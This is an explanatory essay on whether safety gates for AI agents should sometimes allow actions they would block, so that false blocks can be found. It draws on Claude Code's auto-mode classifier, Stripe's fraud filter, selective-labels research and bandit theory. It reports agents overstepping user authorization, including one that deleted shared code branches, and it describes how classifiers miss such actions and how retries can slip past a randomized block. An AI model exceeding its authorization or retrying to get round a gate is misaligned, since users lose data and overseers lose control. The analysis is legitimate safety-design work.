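# Should safety gates ever explore by occasionally permitting risky agent actions?

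## What is a safety gate, and why does it learn only from what it permits?

An AI agent is a language model that uses software to act on a user's behalf, such as by running commands, editing files, sending email and changing databases. A safety gate checks each action the agent proposes and permits it, blocks it or escalates it to someone with more authority. The action runs only after it is permitted. The gate may be a list of rules, a second language model, a person, or some mixture.

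A safety gate can err by permitting a harmful action or by blocking a harmless one. The first mistake usually comes to light through the harm it causes, and whoever maintains the gate can then tighten it. The second stays hidden because the action never runs, so nothing happens that could reveal the mistake. One remedy is to let through a few actions the gate would otherwise block, in order to observe the consequences. Each of these is called an *exploratory permission*. Lenders, fraud departments and medical researchers have long faced similar choices, which statistics and machine learning have studied extensively. In a safety gate, an exploratory permission may cause real damage, and the person harmed may never have agreed to the experiment.

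### Classes, severity and two kinds of error

Suppose an agent handles routine maintenance of a company's customer database, and it proposes to delete every record that nobody has touched for seven years. This is usually sensible, but occasionally one of those records matters because the account still holds money or a court has ordered the company to keep the file.

That particular deletion happens only once, so a gate cannot learn much about it alone. It can learn about an *action class*, a group of actions it treats alike, such as deletions of old database records. *AgentTrust* (2026), a design for checking agents' use of tools, sorts actions into ten types, including file deletions and database queries, plus an eleventh for unknown actions. Types this broad would group the deletion with harmless lookups. Narrower classes separate the two, but each has fewer cases to learn from.

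The *severity* of a class is the distribution of harm from permitting an action in it, which covers both how likely harm is and how large. AI company Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) rates the size of harm from 0, for a fully reversible act such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a production database, the live one that customers depend on, scores 7. The scale doesn't measure how often a deletion goes wrong, which a gate also needs.

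A *false permit* allows an unacceptable action, and a *false block* stops an acceptable one. Escalation postpones the choice. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), it means that the agent waits while a person, a more authorized agent or an outside workflow decides. Under the instructions in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), another gate design, the gate asks a human when, for example, the chain of authorization is unclear, the effect is large and irreversible, or the action covers protected material in bulk. The seven-year deletion could meet all three conditions.

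### A deployed gate: Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In manual mode, it asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve these requests so often (93% of the time, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*) that many stop reading them. In auto mode, an automated check makes most of these decisions instead. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026. By November 12, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, though non-interactive runs and a few other configurations still started in manual mode.

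Auto mode allows most actions without evaluating them. These include reading and searching files, and editing files inside the project folder, where the user can review and undo changes. Everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services, goes to a classifier, a language model with instructions about what to block. The classifier first makes a quick decision about whether to flag the action, with instructions to err toward blocking. If it flags the action, it looks again and reasons step by step before giving a verdict.

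Anthropic reports a false-positive rate (the share of benign actions blocked) and a false-negative rate (the share of dangerous actions let through). These measure false blocks and false permits, respectively.

| | False blocks, 10,000 real tool calls | False permits, 52 real "overeager" actions | False permits, 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
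| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent was trying to help but went past what the user had authorized. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but it is imprecise. It represents about nine of 52 actions, and with so few cases the 95% confidence bounds are near 9% and 30%. (A *confidence bound* is an upper or lower limit on an unknown average that holds with a stated probability.) In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but mistook an earlier remark by the user for consent.

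Error rates like these depend on the cases tested. In an outside test of coding agents, *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that Claude Code's checker missed 67% of 24 actions that exceeded the user's authorization and falsely blocked 42% of authorized ones. When the request to the checker spelled out what the user had authorized, the two rates fell to 8% and 2%. Using a stronger model reduced misses to 1 in 24, but only because that model refused to answer and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. The number of authorized actions wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

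When auto mode denies an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the human what to do. If the agent is running unattended, the process ends. Anthropic argues that this makes false blocks tolerable, since each usually requires only one retry. That seems right about the user's time, but it also means that a false block can pass almost unnoticed, because the agent finds another route and people have little reason to ask whether the original command would have been fine.

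### Blocked actions leave no outcome

If the gate blocks the seven-year deletion, the log contains the command, the time and the gate's reason. The log can't be used to tell whether anyone would have missed the records, because they are still there.

Statisticians call data of this kind *selectively labeled* because the label, meaning the outcome, exists only for the cases that somebody let through. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. The released defendants are not a random sample, since judges pick the ones they trust. This makes it hard to test whether a new system would do better than the judges, because, as D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the data for evaluating a new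 system come from the system it is meant to replace. Learning theorists call a closely related problem "apple tasting". *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces the name to a toy problem in which a learner at a packing plant must spot rotten apples by eye and finds out whether it was right only about the apples it tastes.

More data of the same kind need not help. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a small example that translates easily to gates. Suppose 90% of requests are type A, 10% are type B, and all are harmless. The gate starts out slightly in favor of B and slightly against A, so it permits only B. The B requests all turn out well, and retraining on those results pushes the model's one adjustable number, which sets how strongly it favors B over A, as high as the model allows. A model trained on all the requests would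 have set that number to zero and permitted everything. Instead, the gate keeps blocking nine harmless requests in ten with growing confidence, and every outcome it records matches the model's predictions.

Auto mode does not retrain itself in this way. Its classifier uses a fixed template and never sees the results of commands, which Anthropic removes to keep hostile text away from it. Instead, the company's engineers learn from incidents they collect and revise the system. But their evidence can be biased in the same way. When an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository, Anthropic recorded it in its incident log, whereas refusing a harmless deletion at most irritates a user.

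Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?*, analyze a gate that does update itself. It screens for usefulness and cost rather than for safety. A small, cheap predictor scores each candidate action, an expensive model carries out those above a threshold, and the results train the predictor. Write p_cand(i) for how often candidate i comes up, and e(i) for the probability that the gate lets it run. The predictor then trains on a distribution

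p_train(i) ∝ p_cand(i) · e(i)

in which e(i) depends on the predictor's own score. The gate, in their phrase, "censors its own training data". In the worst case a candidate gets a low score by mistake, never runs, and keeps the low score.

Wang and colleagues point out that adding randomness to a gate's choices does not make it try the actions it blocks. Many learning systems already choose with some randomness. They favor the option with the best score but give the others some chance, and a "temperature" setting controls how much. In Wang and colleagues' rule, a candidate's chance is multiplied by one if its score clears the threshold and by zero if it does not, so a blocked candidate has no chance at any temperature. Say the database gate permits backups and index rebuilds but blocks deletions. Raising the temperature changes the mix of backups and rebuilds, but the gate still permits no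 deletions.

Keeping every candidate's chance of permission above zero does help. Wang and colleagues offer two ways to do this. The gate can follow its usual policy most of the time and, with a small probability ε, draw instead from a policy that might pick any candidate. Or it can audit the suppressed candidates by running a random sample of them at a known rate, set without regard to their scores. Both methods execute actions that the gate would otherwise have stopped.

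The gate sets these probabilities itself, so they are known and can be used to correct the resulting data. The probability that a gate permits an action is the action's *propensity*, e(i). If a deletion ran with propensity 1 in 50, its outcome counts fifty times, to represent the similar deletions that did not run. Weighting by 1/e(i) gives an unbiased estimate of the predictor's error over all candidates, including those the gate usually blocks. The estimate can be very noisy, because a single odd outcome also counts fifty times. How large the smallest propensity must be while both the gate and the stream of candidates keep changing is an open question, which Wang and colleagues consider the problem in their framework "most in need of theory".

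I would add that the audits differ in the harm they can do. In their setting, a wasted audit mostly wastes computing time, although their accounting for tool-using agents also includes irrecoverable side effects. In the database case, the audit deletes someone's records. Some gates deliberately rule out such audits. Auto mode's classifier, for example, is designed never to approve a category of actions that includes sending a user's secrets to an outside party, which amounts to a propensity of zero by policy.

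### Why false blocks last

Missing outcomes are more damaging because they hide false blocks more than false permits. When a gate wrongly permits a class of actions, the agent keeps running them, and each run is another chance for harm to appear and correct the gate. Once the gate wrongly blocks a class, there are no new outcomes to reveal the mistake.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the *hot stove effect*. *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* explains that the name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a hot stove again, or on a cold one. Denrell and March argued that apparent timidity or resistance to change in people and organizations can come from the ordinary habit of repeating what worked, because that habit cuts off information about options that turned out badly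 at first.

The bias can arise even when the gate blocks a class only partially. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who draws two payoffs from a distribution with a true average of zero. If the two look good, the learner draws ten more; if they look bad, only one more. With a standard deviation of 1, the average of all the draws is −0.141 in expectation, and about 59% of learners end up below zero. This happens because ten new draws shrink a lucky first average of +1 to about +1/6 on average, while a single new draw shrinks an unlucky −1 only to −2/3. The bias fades as observations accumulate. In Denrell's model with normal distributions, even Bayesian learners, who give each observation its proper weight, are right on average, but more than half of them still underestimate the option.

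Suppose a gate that blocks outright allows three trial deletions of old records, then permanently blocks that class of action if any of the three does harm. These deletions do harm 5% of the time and the company would tolerate 10%, so the gate should permit them. All three trials go well with probability 0.95³, or about 86%, which leaves about a 14% chance that the gate wrongly blocks the class. If a company has twenty such classes, all of them acceptable, it should expect the gate to block nearly three of them permanently.

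Afterwards the log provides only weak evidence that the block is justified, even though the observed harm rate is well over the 10% limit. One harm in at most three trials is a rate of a third or more, but the 95% lower confidence bound on the true rate is only about 1.7% if the harm came on the third trial, and 5% if it came on the first.

By contrast, the gate should block a class that does harm 20% of the time. Such a class has about a 51% chance (0.8³) of causing no harm in the three trials, so at this point the gate is much more likely to wrongly permit a class than to wrongly block one. If the gate keeps counting, the error is unlikely to last, because the chance of thirty more deletions without harm is about 0.1%. But people suffer the harms in the meantime, and the correction depends on someone noticing them. That is likely when a customer's account vanishes, and much less likely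 when a secret leaks or when the harm is a catastrophe that happens once in ten thousand runs.

A more forgiving rule reduces false blocks but lets more bad classes through. If the gate blocked a class only after two harms in the three trials, it would block the good class 0.7% of the time, but it would permit the bad one about 90% of the time. Denrell and March concluded more generally that protections against rejecting a good option too early also make sticking with a poor one more likely.

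### The gate as a bandit problem

Mathematicians study this trade-off as a *bandit problem*, in which a chooser repeatedly picks among options, called "arms", and learns an arm's payoff only by picking it. For a single action class, the gate has two arms, permit and block, and it learns nothing from blocking. The *baseline* is the established policy, whose performance is already known, and any exploration is judged against it. In the database case, the baseline might be to block every deletion by the agent and have an employee clear out old records once a year.

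*Regret* is the total shortfall against always choosing the best allowed option. If permitting the deletions would be worth $20 a night more than blocking them, a hundred nights of wrongful blocking add up to $2,000 of regret, and the total keeps growing until the block is lifted. In *Apple Tasting* (2023), a problem counts as learnable only if some method keeps regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average loss per round shrinks toward zero. A gate that permanently blocks the deletions doesn't achieve this, because its average loss stays at $20 a night.

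A gate may sometimes do better to stop exploring. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) derives the best policy for a decision-maker who accepts or rejects a series of similar cases and sees outcomes only for those accepted. If later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the best policy is lenient at first, grows stricter as evidence accumulates, and may eventually stop accepting for good. Stopping leaves any error in the estimate uncorrected, but it is still the best choice when the expected losses from further trials outweigh the benefits. If only the long-run average reward matters, the best policy keeps some chance of acceptance whatever the evidence so far. However, the model treats all failures as equally bad, while a gate's failures can differ enormously in severity.

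### Permitting more and checking more

A gate can also explore with much less risk by checking more, for example by sending more proposals to a human reviewer or trying the deletion on a copy of the database. Or it can explore by permitting more, as the payments company Stripe has done by approving at random a small share of the payments that its fraud filter would have blocked. Only permitting more produces a real outcome for an action that the gate would have stopped, and only it exposes anyone to the action's real consequences.

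*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists some common forms of oversight, including approval before an action runs and review afterwards. Review afterwards improves the data on classes of action that the gate already permits, but adds nothing on those it blocks. Approval beforehand supplies a person's opinion about a blocked action, but an outcome only if that person says yes. The opinion may also be unreliable. When Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through permission requests that included one clearly dangerous command, the testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. If a company doubled the number of people reviewing its agent's proposed deletions and they rejected every one, it would still have no outcomes from which to learn how often such deletions do harm.

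## How do fraud filters and lenders learn about the cases they reject?

Payment companies face the same problem as a safety gate, but they handle millions of similar cases and can put a price on each mistake. Stripe, which processes card payments for online businesses, scores every payment for fraud and blocks the ones that score high. Nobody disputes a blocked payment, so Stripe doesn't find out whether it was legitimate.

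*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk by Manapat, describes what went wrong when Stripe retrained its fraud filter. In the talk's example, engineers train a model on payments from January to September, test it on October's, and block everything that scores above 50. They leave out the two most recent months because a cardholder can take that long to notice and dispute a fraudulent charge. When Stripe repeated the procedure a year later with the same features and algorithm, the new model performed much worse, first in testing and then on live payments.

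Manapat attributed a drop this large to the training data, although fraudsters do also adapt. The old model had already blocked the frauds it recognized, so the new model had few examples of them to learn from. In the abstract for a 2015 version of the talk, Manapat warned that a model trained this way is biased toward the "residual fraud" that the previous model missed.

### Letting a few blocked payments through

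Stripe's first solution was to let through a random 5% of the payments it would have blocked. Manapat illustrated the arithmetic with made-up figures for a million payments.

| Fraud score | Payments | Outcomes observed | Frauds observed | Estimated frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |

Each high-scoring payment that Stripe lets through represents twenty, so 4,000 observed frauds imply about 80,000. Recall, the share of all fraud that the filter flags, is therefore about 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. The other 1,000 payments in the sample were legitimate, which implies that the filter flags about 20,000 legitimate payments. Without the random approvals, Stripe would know only about the 10,000 frauds that the filter missed. To learn the rest, Stripe let through 4,000 frauds that it could have stopped.

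This is the same correction as for a gate's random audits, and statisticians call it *inverse-propensity weighting*. For payment i, let y_i be 1 if the payment is fraudulent and 0 if it is honest. Let A_i be 1 if Stripe permits it and 0 if not, and let e_i be the propensity. The estimated number of frauds is

Σ A_i · y_i / e_i

Over repeated draws, A_i averages e_i, so each fraud contributes 1 on average, whatever its score. Stripe used the same weights to train new models, so the models learned from an approximation of the payments that would have arrived without a filter.

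Using the same 5% for every score is wasteful, though. A payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, so letting it through costs money and reveals little, while one that scores 51 could easily be legitimate. Stripe therefore lowered the probability of letting a payment through as its score rose. In Manapat's examples, that probability is 30% at a score of 55, 20% at 65, and perhaps 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 at 100.

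Manapat suggested treating this as a budget. A company's risk team might allow $10,000 a month in deliberate fraud losses, and the engineers would spend most of it on payments that score just over 50. If the average fraud were $100, the uniform rule in the table would cost $400,000. At the same 80% fraud rate, a $10,000 budget would cover about 125 random approvals, 100 of them fraudulent. From that sample, the team could estimate the fraud rate only to within about seven percentage points.

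Because Stripe records every propensity, its engineers can also evaluate filters that they never ran. Suppose four payments went through:

| Score | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Honest | 1 |
| 45 | Fraud | 1 |
| 60 | Honest | 4 |
| 65 | Fraud | 5 |

The payments that score over 50 have a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so precision, the share of blocked payments that are fraudulent, is 56%. Raising the threshold to 62 would let the legitimate payment through and bring precision to 100%, while recall would stay at 5 out of 6. Four payments are too few to prove anything, but with millions of records the engineers can compare as many candidate filters as they like.

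### When the weights get too large

Very small propensities make the estimates unstable. If the draws are independent, the variance of the estimated number of frauds is

Σ y_i · (1 − e_i) / e_i

At a propensity of 5%, each fraud adds 19 to the variance of the estimate. For the 80,000 frauds in the first table, the standard deviation is therefore about 1,230, so the estimate would usually land within 2,400 of the truth. If instead 8,000 frauds score 100 and each goes through with probability 1 in 10,000, there is a 45% chance that none gets through and the estimate is zero. Each fraud that does get through adds 10,000 to the estimate.

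Stripe had this problem when it tracked its filter's performance over a rolling 90-day window. The figures jumped whenever a payment with a huge weight entered or left the window. The problem is worse for a safety gate because the most dangerous classes of action most need a tiny propensity.

Retries cause a different problem because repeated attempts at the same action aren't separate cases. A fraudster whose card is declined may try it ten times in a row, so Manapat recommended making one random decision for the whole checkout session. An agent may also retry a blocked deletion. If each attempt had a fresh 5% chance of being allowed, an agent that tried ten times would have about a 40% chance of getting through at least once.

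### What Stripe does now

The talk describes Stripe's practice in the 2010s. In *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, another talk from 2018, Senthil Nathan still listed this kind of evaluation as one of three major problems Stripe had faced in building the filter. By about 2023, according to Stripe's *How we built it*, the company had moved to a deep neural network and was blocking 0.1% of legitimate payments. Stripe's more recent guide, *Optimizing payments at scale*, puts the figure below 0.05%. A company can't calculate such a rate without estimating how blocked payments would have turned out, but neither account explains how Stripe makes that estimate or mentions random approvals.

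According to the newer guide, Stripe can block a payment, present a puzzle that filters out bots, or request 3DS, an extra authentication step. Stripe treats this choice as a *contextual bandit*, a bandit problem in which the best option depends on the details of the case, and picks the option with the highest expected profit. It can also refund a payment after approving it, for instance if someone uses the same card in a confirmed fraud elsewhere.

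These options limit the damage from a mistaken approval, but an extra check changes what the company learns. If a risky payment passes authentication and nobody disputes it, Stripe learns how such payments turn out with the check, but little about how they would turn out without it, because the check may have made many fraudsters give up.

### Apple tasting: how often to sample

Manapat gave no formula for choosing the 5%. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long had proposed one in 2000 for the apple-tasting problem. Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé (2020), in *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance*, describe the rule. The learner tastes an apple that it predicts to be bad with probability

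√((m + 1) / t)

where m is the number of mistakes so far and t is the number of apples tasted. With no mistakes, the chance is 10% when t is 100 and 1% when t is 10,000. Three mistakes would double that last figure to 2%. The learner thus samples less as evidence accumulates, and more if it has often been wrong.

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long also bounded the cost of one-sided feedback. Take a learner that sees the truth about every apple, and suppose it tastes at most M₊ rotten apples and discards at most M₋ good ones. As *Apple Tasting* reports, they showed how to convert it into a learner that sees only what it tastes and whose expected number of mistakes over T apples is at most

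M₊ + 2√(T · M₋)

If M₊ is 5 and M₋ is 4, a learner with full feedback makes at most nine mistakes. With one-sided feedback, the bound is 405 mistakes for ten thousand apples and 4,005 for a million, so the bound on the error rate falls from about 4% to 0.4%. The square root comes from sampling. If the chance of sampling is 1/√t, where t counts every apple so far, tasted or not, the chances add up to about 2√T over T apples. On some problems, every learner must make at least ¼√(T · M₋) mistakes.

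*Apple Tasting* shows that if one of the candidate rules is always right, the best achievable number of mistakes over T cases either stays below a constant, grows like √T, or grows like T, depending on the problem. When it grows like T, the learner never improves much. If the learner also saw the outcomes of the cases it rejects, growth like √T wouldn't occur.

Which of these happens can depend on the direction of the feedback. If exactly one kind of action is harmful, a gate can permit everything until the harm occurs and then block that kind forever, making only one mistake. If exactly one kind is acceptable, the gate has to keep trying actions it believes are harmful to find the exception, and its mistakes grow like √T. Counting mistakes ignores their severity, so the permissive gate scores extremely well even if its one mistake destroys the customer database.

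In practice, actions in the same class rarely have such consistent outcomes. Deleting old records, for example, sometimes does harm and sometimes doesn't. *Apple Tasting* proves that even with noisy outcomes like these, regret growth can be kept close to √T if the set of candidate rules is simple enough by a formal measure.

A gate doesn't have to sample at random to get guarantees of this kind. Chase and Mehalel found in 2025 that the gap between deterministic and randomized learners is a factor of √(log T), which grows very slowly, when a perfect rule exists, according to *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026). Devale and colleagues let the learner choose the order in which it considers the apples. For some problems, this keeps mistakes to about log n for n apples, a rate that doesn't appear when an adversary picks the order. A gate can't choose what an agent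 proposes next, but a company with a backlog of proposed deletions could choose which ones to try first.

The theory is designed for the worst case, and ordinary cases may need less exploration. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) mentions a spam-filtering test in which the approach of Helmbold, Littlestone and Long did worse than a simple greedy strategy, which always acts on its current best guess.

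### The bank-loan problem

In the *bank-loan problem*, as Pacchiano and colleagues define it, a lender sees an applicant's details and accepts or rejects the application. A repaid loan earns 1, a default costs 1 and a rejection earns nothing. As with a safety gate, wrongful rejections are the errors that tend to persist.

Their remedy, PLOT, gives unfamiliar applicants the benefit of the doubt. Before deciding on an applicant, it adds that person to the training data with a made-up label of "repaid", retrains the model, and accepts the applicant if the retrained model predicts repayment. The made-up label can change the prediction when the data contain few similar applicants, but not when they contain many who defaulted. In their tests, PLOT was three to five times as likely to overrule the rejection of a creditworthy applicant as that of an uncreditworthy one.

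Favoring unfamiliar applicants suits lending because the bank can lose only one loan on each. A safety gate that worked this way would favor agent commands it had rarely seen, but their unfamiliarity may be the best reason to block them.

Lenders can try to avoid exploring by guessing how rejected applicants would have behaved, which the credit industry calls *reject inference*. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, 2024) tested this with data from a randomized trial that represented the whole population of borrowers. Reject inference improved the scoring model only modestly. Correcting the model's evaluation for the missing outcomes helped more, raising profit by about 8% when the lender used the corrected evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept. But establishing either result required data from the randomized trial, which was itself a form of exploration.

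### Does the lender need to randomize?

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) argues for approving some applicants at random. In its model, a repaid loan earns 1 − c and a default costs c, so a lender who knew every applicant's true probability of repaying would accept exactly those whose probability is at least c. For a deletion that saves $20 if it goes well and costs $20,000 if it doesn't, c is about 0.999.

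The best policy under full knowledge is therefore a fixed cutoff. But a lender that starts with the wrong cutoff and retrains only on the loans it approved may never find the right one. Kilbertus's thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), describes an extreme case in which a fixed rule makes no mistakes among the applicants it accepts, and the lender revises the rule only in response to mistakes. The rule then never changes, however many good applicants it turns away. Similarly, if the actions a gate permits have never done harm, nobody can tell from its record whether the gate is excellent or far too strict.

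Kilbertus and colleagues propose policies that give every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance without fully randomizing decisions. In bail, full randomization would mean releasing defendants by coin flip.

In Wei's model, the lender starts out lenient and may eventually stop lending for good. Wei finds that randomization is unnecessary if later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Kilbertus and colleagues disagree with Wei because their objective leaves out the losses from bad loans made while learning, which Wei counts.

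Whether exploring is worthwhile can depend on how much future cases matter. Suppose a lender needs an 80% repayment rate to break even and starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, so it expects 50%. If each loan counts 99% as much as the one before, Wei's formula implies that the lender should make the first loan despite the expected loss, because a good borrower pool would be profitable for a long time. If each loan counts only 95% as much, the formula implies that the lender should never lend. Similarly, a gate that will see only a few more deletions of a certain kind has little to gain from permitting one as a test.

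A gate can learn from trials it selects by a fixed rule, as PLOT does. But if it selects them at random, the engineers know each case's probability of being selected, so they can estimate the rate of false blocks without relying on the model whose mistakes they are trying to find.

### Exploring only near the threshold

Excluding the worst-looking cases from exploration also reduces its cost. *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration* (2021) sets two cutoffs on the applicant's score, a threshold θ and a lower bound LB. The lender accepts everyone above θ, accepts those between LB and θ with probability ε, and rejects everyone below LB. It recalculates both cutoffs as outcomes arrive. Stripe's falling propensity curve applies the same idea more gradually.

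*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) extends this work and bases the restriction on the cost of a wrong acceptance, which rises the further an applicant falls below the threshold. *Generalization Error Bounds for Learning under Censored Feedback* (2024) divides the possible error into parts for cases above the threshold, in the explored band and below the band. Sampling the band reduces an error that more data from above the threshold would never remove, but the restriction leaves cases below the band unobserved.

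If a gate has badly misjudged a class, that class may score well below the band. In the earlier example of a gate that blocks nine harmless requests in ten, every harmless request it blocks could score too low to be tried. The band can move down as the gate corrects its estimates, but only if the gate can learn about lower-scoring cases from those just below the threshold.

Safety gates face a further difficulty because an action near the threshold can still cause a large loss. If a gate ranks actions by expected harm, a 1% chance of $1,000 in damage ranks the same as a one-in-a-million chance of $10 million, since both have an expected harm of $10. A hundred trials of the first action would probably cause damage at least once, but a hundred trials of the second would almost certainly go well and reveal almost nothing about the danger.

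### Do agent actions share the features that make this tolerable?

Stripe could budget for the fraud it deliberately let through because it knew the size of each payment before approving it. A fraudulent $200 payment costs roughly $200 plus fees, and whoever bears the loss can be repaid in money. A lender's loss is similarly limited to the loan and the cost of collecting it. Bail decisions have no such limit, since a released defendant may injure someone in a way that money can't fully compensate. The potential loss from agent actions varies. If the company keeps a backup, restoring deleted records may take an hour. Without a backup, the loss depends on what the records contained, and the gate may not have that information.

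Large numbers of similar cases also help. In Stripe's invented example, letting through 5% of the payments that would be blocked yields 5,000 outcomes from one million payments, and every payment comes with much the same information. An agent, by contrast, may delete seven-year-old records only once a year. An AI company could pool deletions from thousands of customers, but the same command that clears a test database at one firm may erase a bank's legal archive at another, so the pooled data would cover many uses of the command but provide very little evidence about the harm.

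Payment outcomes also arrive within about two months, because cardholders read their statements and want their money back. Honest customers complain about false blocks too, and a business that knows a blocked payment was legitimate can tell Stripe to allow future ones, according to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*. A crashed server gets attention just as quickly. But a missing record may go unnoticed until an audit years later, and a company may never trace a leaked password to the action that exposed it. If 5% of deletions do harm and only half of those harms surface within the gate's 60-day window, the gate will measure a harm rate of 2.5%. Inverse-propensity weighting can't correct this, because the missing outcomes are from actions the gate permitted.

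Some agent actions resemble payments in all of these ways. A customer-service agent that can issue refunds of up to $50 may handle hundreds of similar requests a week. The company can lose at most $50 on each, and an employee can check within days whether the customer was entitled to the money.

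## When is an exploratory permission worth its expected harm?

Stripe's risk team could set a monthly budget for deliberate fraud losses without working out how much the resulting information was worth. Decision theorists try to work this out using the *value of information*, which is the expected improvement in later decisions from learning something before making them. If no possible result would change those decisions, the information is worth nothing. A company that has resolved never to let an agent delete customer records would gain nothing from permitting one deletion to see what happens, and it might lose the records.

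When the result of a trial could change later decisions, its value grows with the number of those decisions. Suppose that permitting a harmless class of deletions saves an employee ten minutes each time. Discovering that the class is harmless saves twenty minutes if it comes up twice more, and about two working weeks if it comes up five hundred more times. The trial carries the same risk in both cases.

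### A worked example

Suppose an agent proposes a new class of action, and the company thinks there is a 20% chance that the class is harmless. If it isn't, every use costs 10. Each permitted use also brings a benefit of 1, and a blocked request brings nothing. Considered alone, permitting the first request is a bad bet, with an expected value of

1 − 0.8 × 10 = −7

But the first use also reveals which kind of class this is, since a harmful class does damage every time. The gate can therefore permit requests until the first harm and then block the class. If N requests arrive in all, a harmless class brings in N. A harmful one brings 1 − 10 = −9 on the first request and nothing afterwards. The expected total is

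0.2N − 0.8 × 9 = 0.2N − 7.2

which is positive once N exceeds 36. With 100 requests the expected gain is 12.8, even though there is an 80% chance that the company simply loses 9. The company doesn't need to know N in advance. As long as the number of requests doesn't depend on whether the class is harmful, only the expected number matters.

More generally, let p be the chance that the class is harmless, b the benefit of a use and c the cost of a harmful one, with c greater than b. Exploring pays when the expected number of requests exceeds

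(1 − p)(c − b) / (p · b)

| Chance harmless | Benefit per use | Cost per harmful use | Break-even number of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 10 | 36 |
| 50% | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 5% | 1 | 10 | 171 |
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 891 |
| 20% | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 10 | 76 |
| 20% | 1 | 100 | 396 |
| 20% | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The benefit of permitting an action is how much more it achieves than whatever happens after a block. When Claude Code's auto mode denies an action, the agent looks for another route. If that route achieves half as much, permission adds only 0.5 and the break-even number rises to 76. If it achieves nine-tenths as much, the number rises to 396. Easy workarounds therefore make false blocks more tolerable and weaken the case for finding and correcting them.

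*Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) analyzes a more general version, in which users of a new technology don't know how often it will fail. Its example is the lithium-ion airliner battery. After suspected battery fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium batteries for its A350. If a good technology never fails, the best policy is to try the new one only if the initial probability that it is good is above some cutoff, and to abandon it permanently after the first failure. In the worked example, the cutoff is a 20% chance of being harmless with 36 requests ahead, about 8% with 100, and under 1% with 1,000.

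If a good technology also fails occasionally, one failure doesn't prove that the technology is bad, and the best policy may be to keep using it. The same applies to deleting old records.

### Why a gate that looks one step ahead never explores

A gate that weighs each request on its own calculates an expected value of −7 for permitting the action, so it blocks. Blocking produces no outcome to learn from, so the gate will still block the five-hundredth request. Counting one later request raises the expected value only to −6.8, and the total doesn't become positive until the gate counts 36 later requests.

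Even with better prediction, the problem remains as long as there is uncertainty. Wang and colleagues say that their screening method is no substitute for exploration when the predictor is uncertain.

Shortsightedness can also lead to trying things in the wrong order. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, illustrate this with a puzzle called Pandora's box. You have a prize worth 10 and can open one or both of two boxes, paying 1 for each. Box A contains a prize worth 14 with probability 1/2, box B contains one worth 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. You can keep only one prize.

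If you could open only one box, A would be better because it adds 1 to your expected result, while B adds 0.6. But if you can open the second box after finding the first one empty, starting with A yields 11.3 on average and starting with B yields 11.4. B, the long shot, should go first because you can still open A if B is empty. The difference is small here, but in other versions of the puzzle it can be arbitrarily large.

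### The Gittins index

In the 1970s, the statistician John Gittins found a general solution for a large family of such problems. It gives each option a number, now called the *Gittins index*, and always chooses the option with the highest one. The index of an uncertain option is the sure payment per round that would be exactly as attractive. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, gives it as the largest value, over all stopping rules τ, of

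E[r₀ + βr₁ + … + β^(τ−1) r_(τ−1)] / E[1 + β + … + β^(τ−1)]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the payoffs from trying the option repeatedly, and β is the discount factor, the weight of each round relative to the one before. A stopping rule determines when to give up, based only on what has happened so far, and must allow at least one trial. The numerator is the expected discounted payoff before giving up, and the denominator is the expected discounted time spent.

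In the worked example, the best stopping rule is to stop permitting the class after the first harm. If β is 0.99, a harmless class is worth 100 in total, so the numerator of the index is 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 9 = 12.8. The denominator is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 1 = 20.8, which gives an index of about 0.62. Blocking is worth 0, which is less than the index, so the gate should try the class. If the agent had a workaround worth more than 0.62 per request, the gate should block instead.

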